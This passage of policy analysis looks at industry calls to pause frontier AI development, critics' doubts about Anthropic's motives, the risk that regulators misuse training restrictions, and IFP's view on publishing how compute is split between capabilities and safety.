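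Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public days before its June statement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects talk of an intelligence explosion with the promises of the AI boom, at a time when Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Parekh reports, however, that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported his first call for a slowdown, made in September, within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

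A company's warning can be true even when the company has a financial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to look at who gains from a rule. Anthropic's limits on customers who build AI models, for instance, also protect it from competitors. A waiting period that applies to every leading company is harder to explain as self-interest, though the company with the best new model would lose the most from it.

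Restrictions also create powers that officials could abuse. An agency that can stop a company's internal training could delay one developer and approve another, or demand favors in return for approval. IFP therefore opposes any system that would concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious ones at a disadvantage. Rules would be harder to misuse if they applied only above a high threshold, required written reasons for each decision and expired unless lawmakers renewed them.

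Requiring companies to report how they divide their compute would give officials much less power than letting them block training. IFP wants companies to publish this breakdown but doesn't recommend a legal mandate. It calls on employees to encourage their leaders to share the information. Encouragement may not be enough, since Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have examined the split between capabilities and safety. Without that breakdown, nobody outside a company could tell whether a pacing plan had moved any compute.
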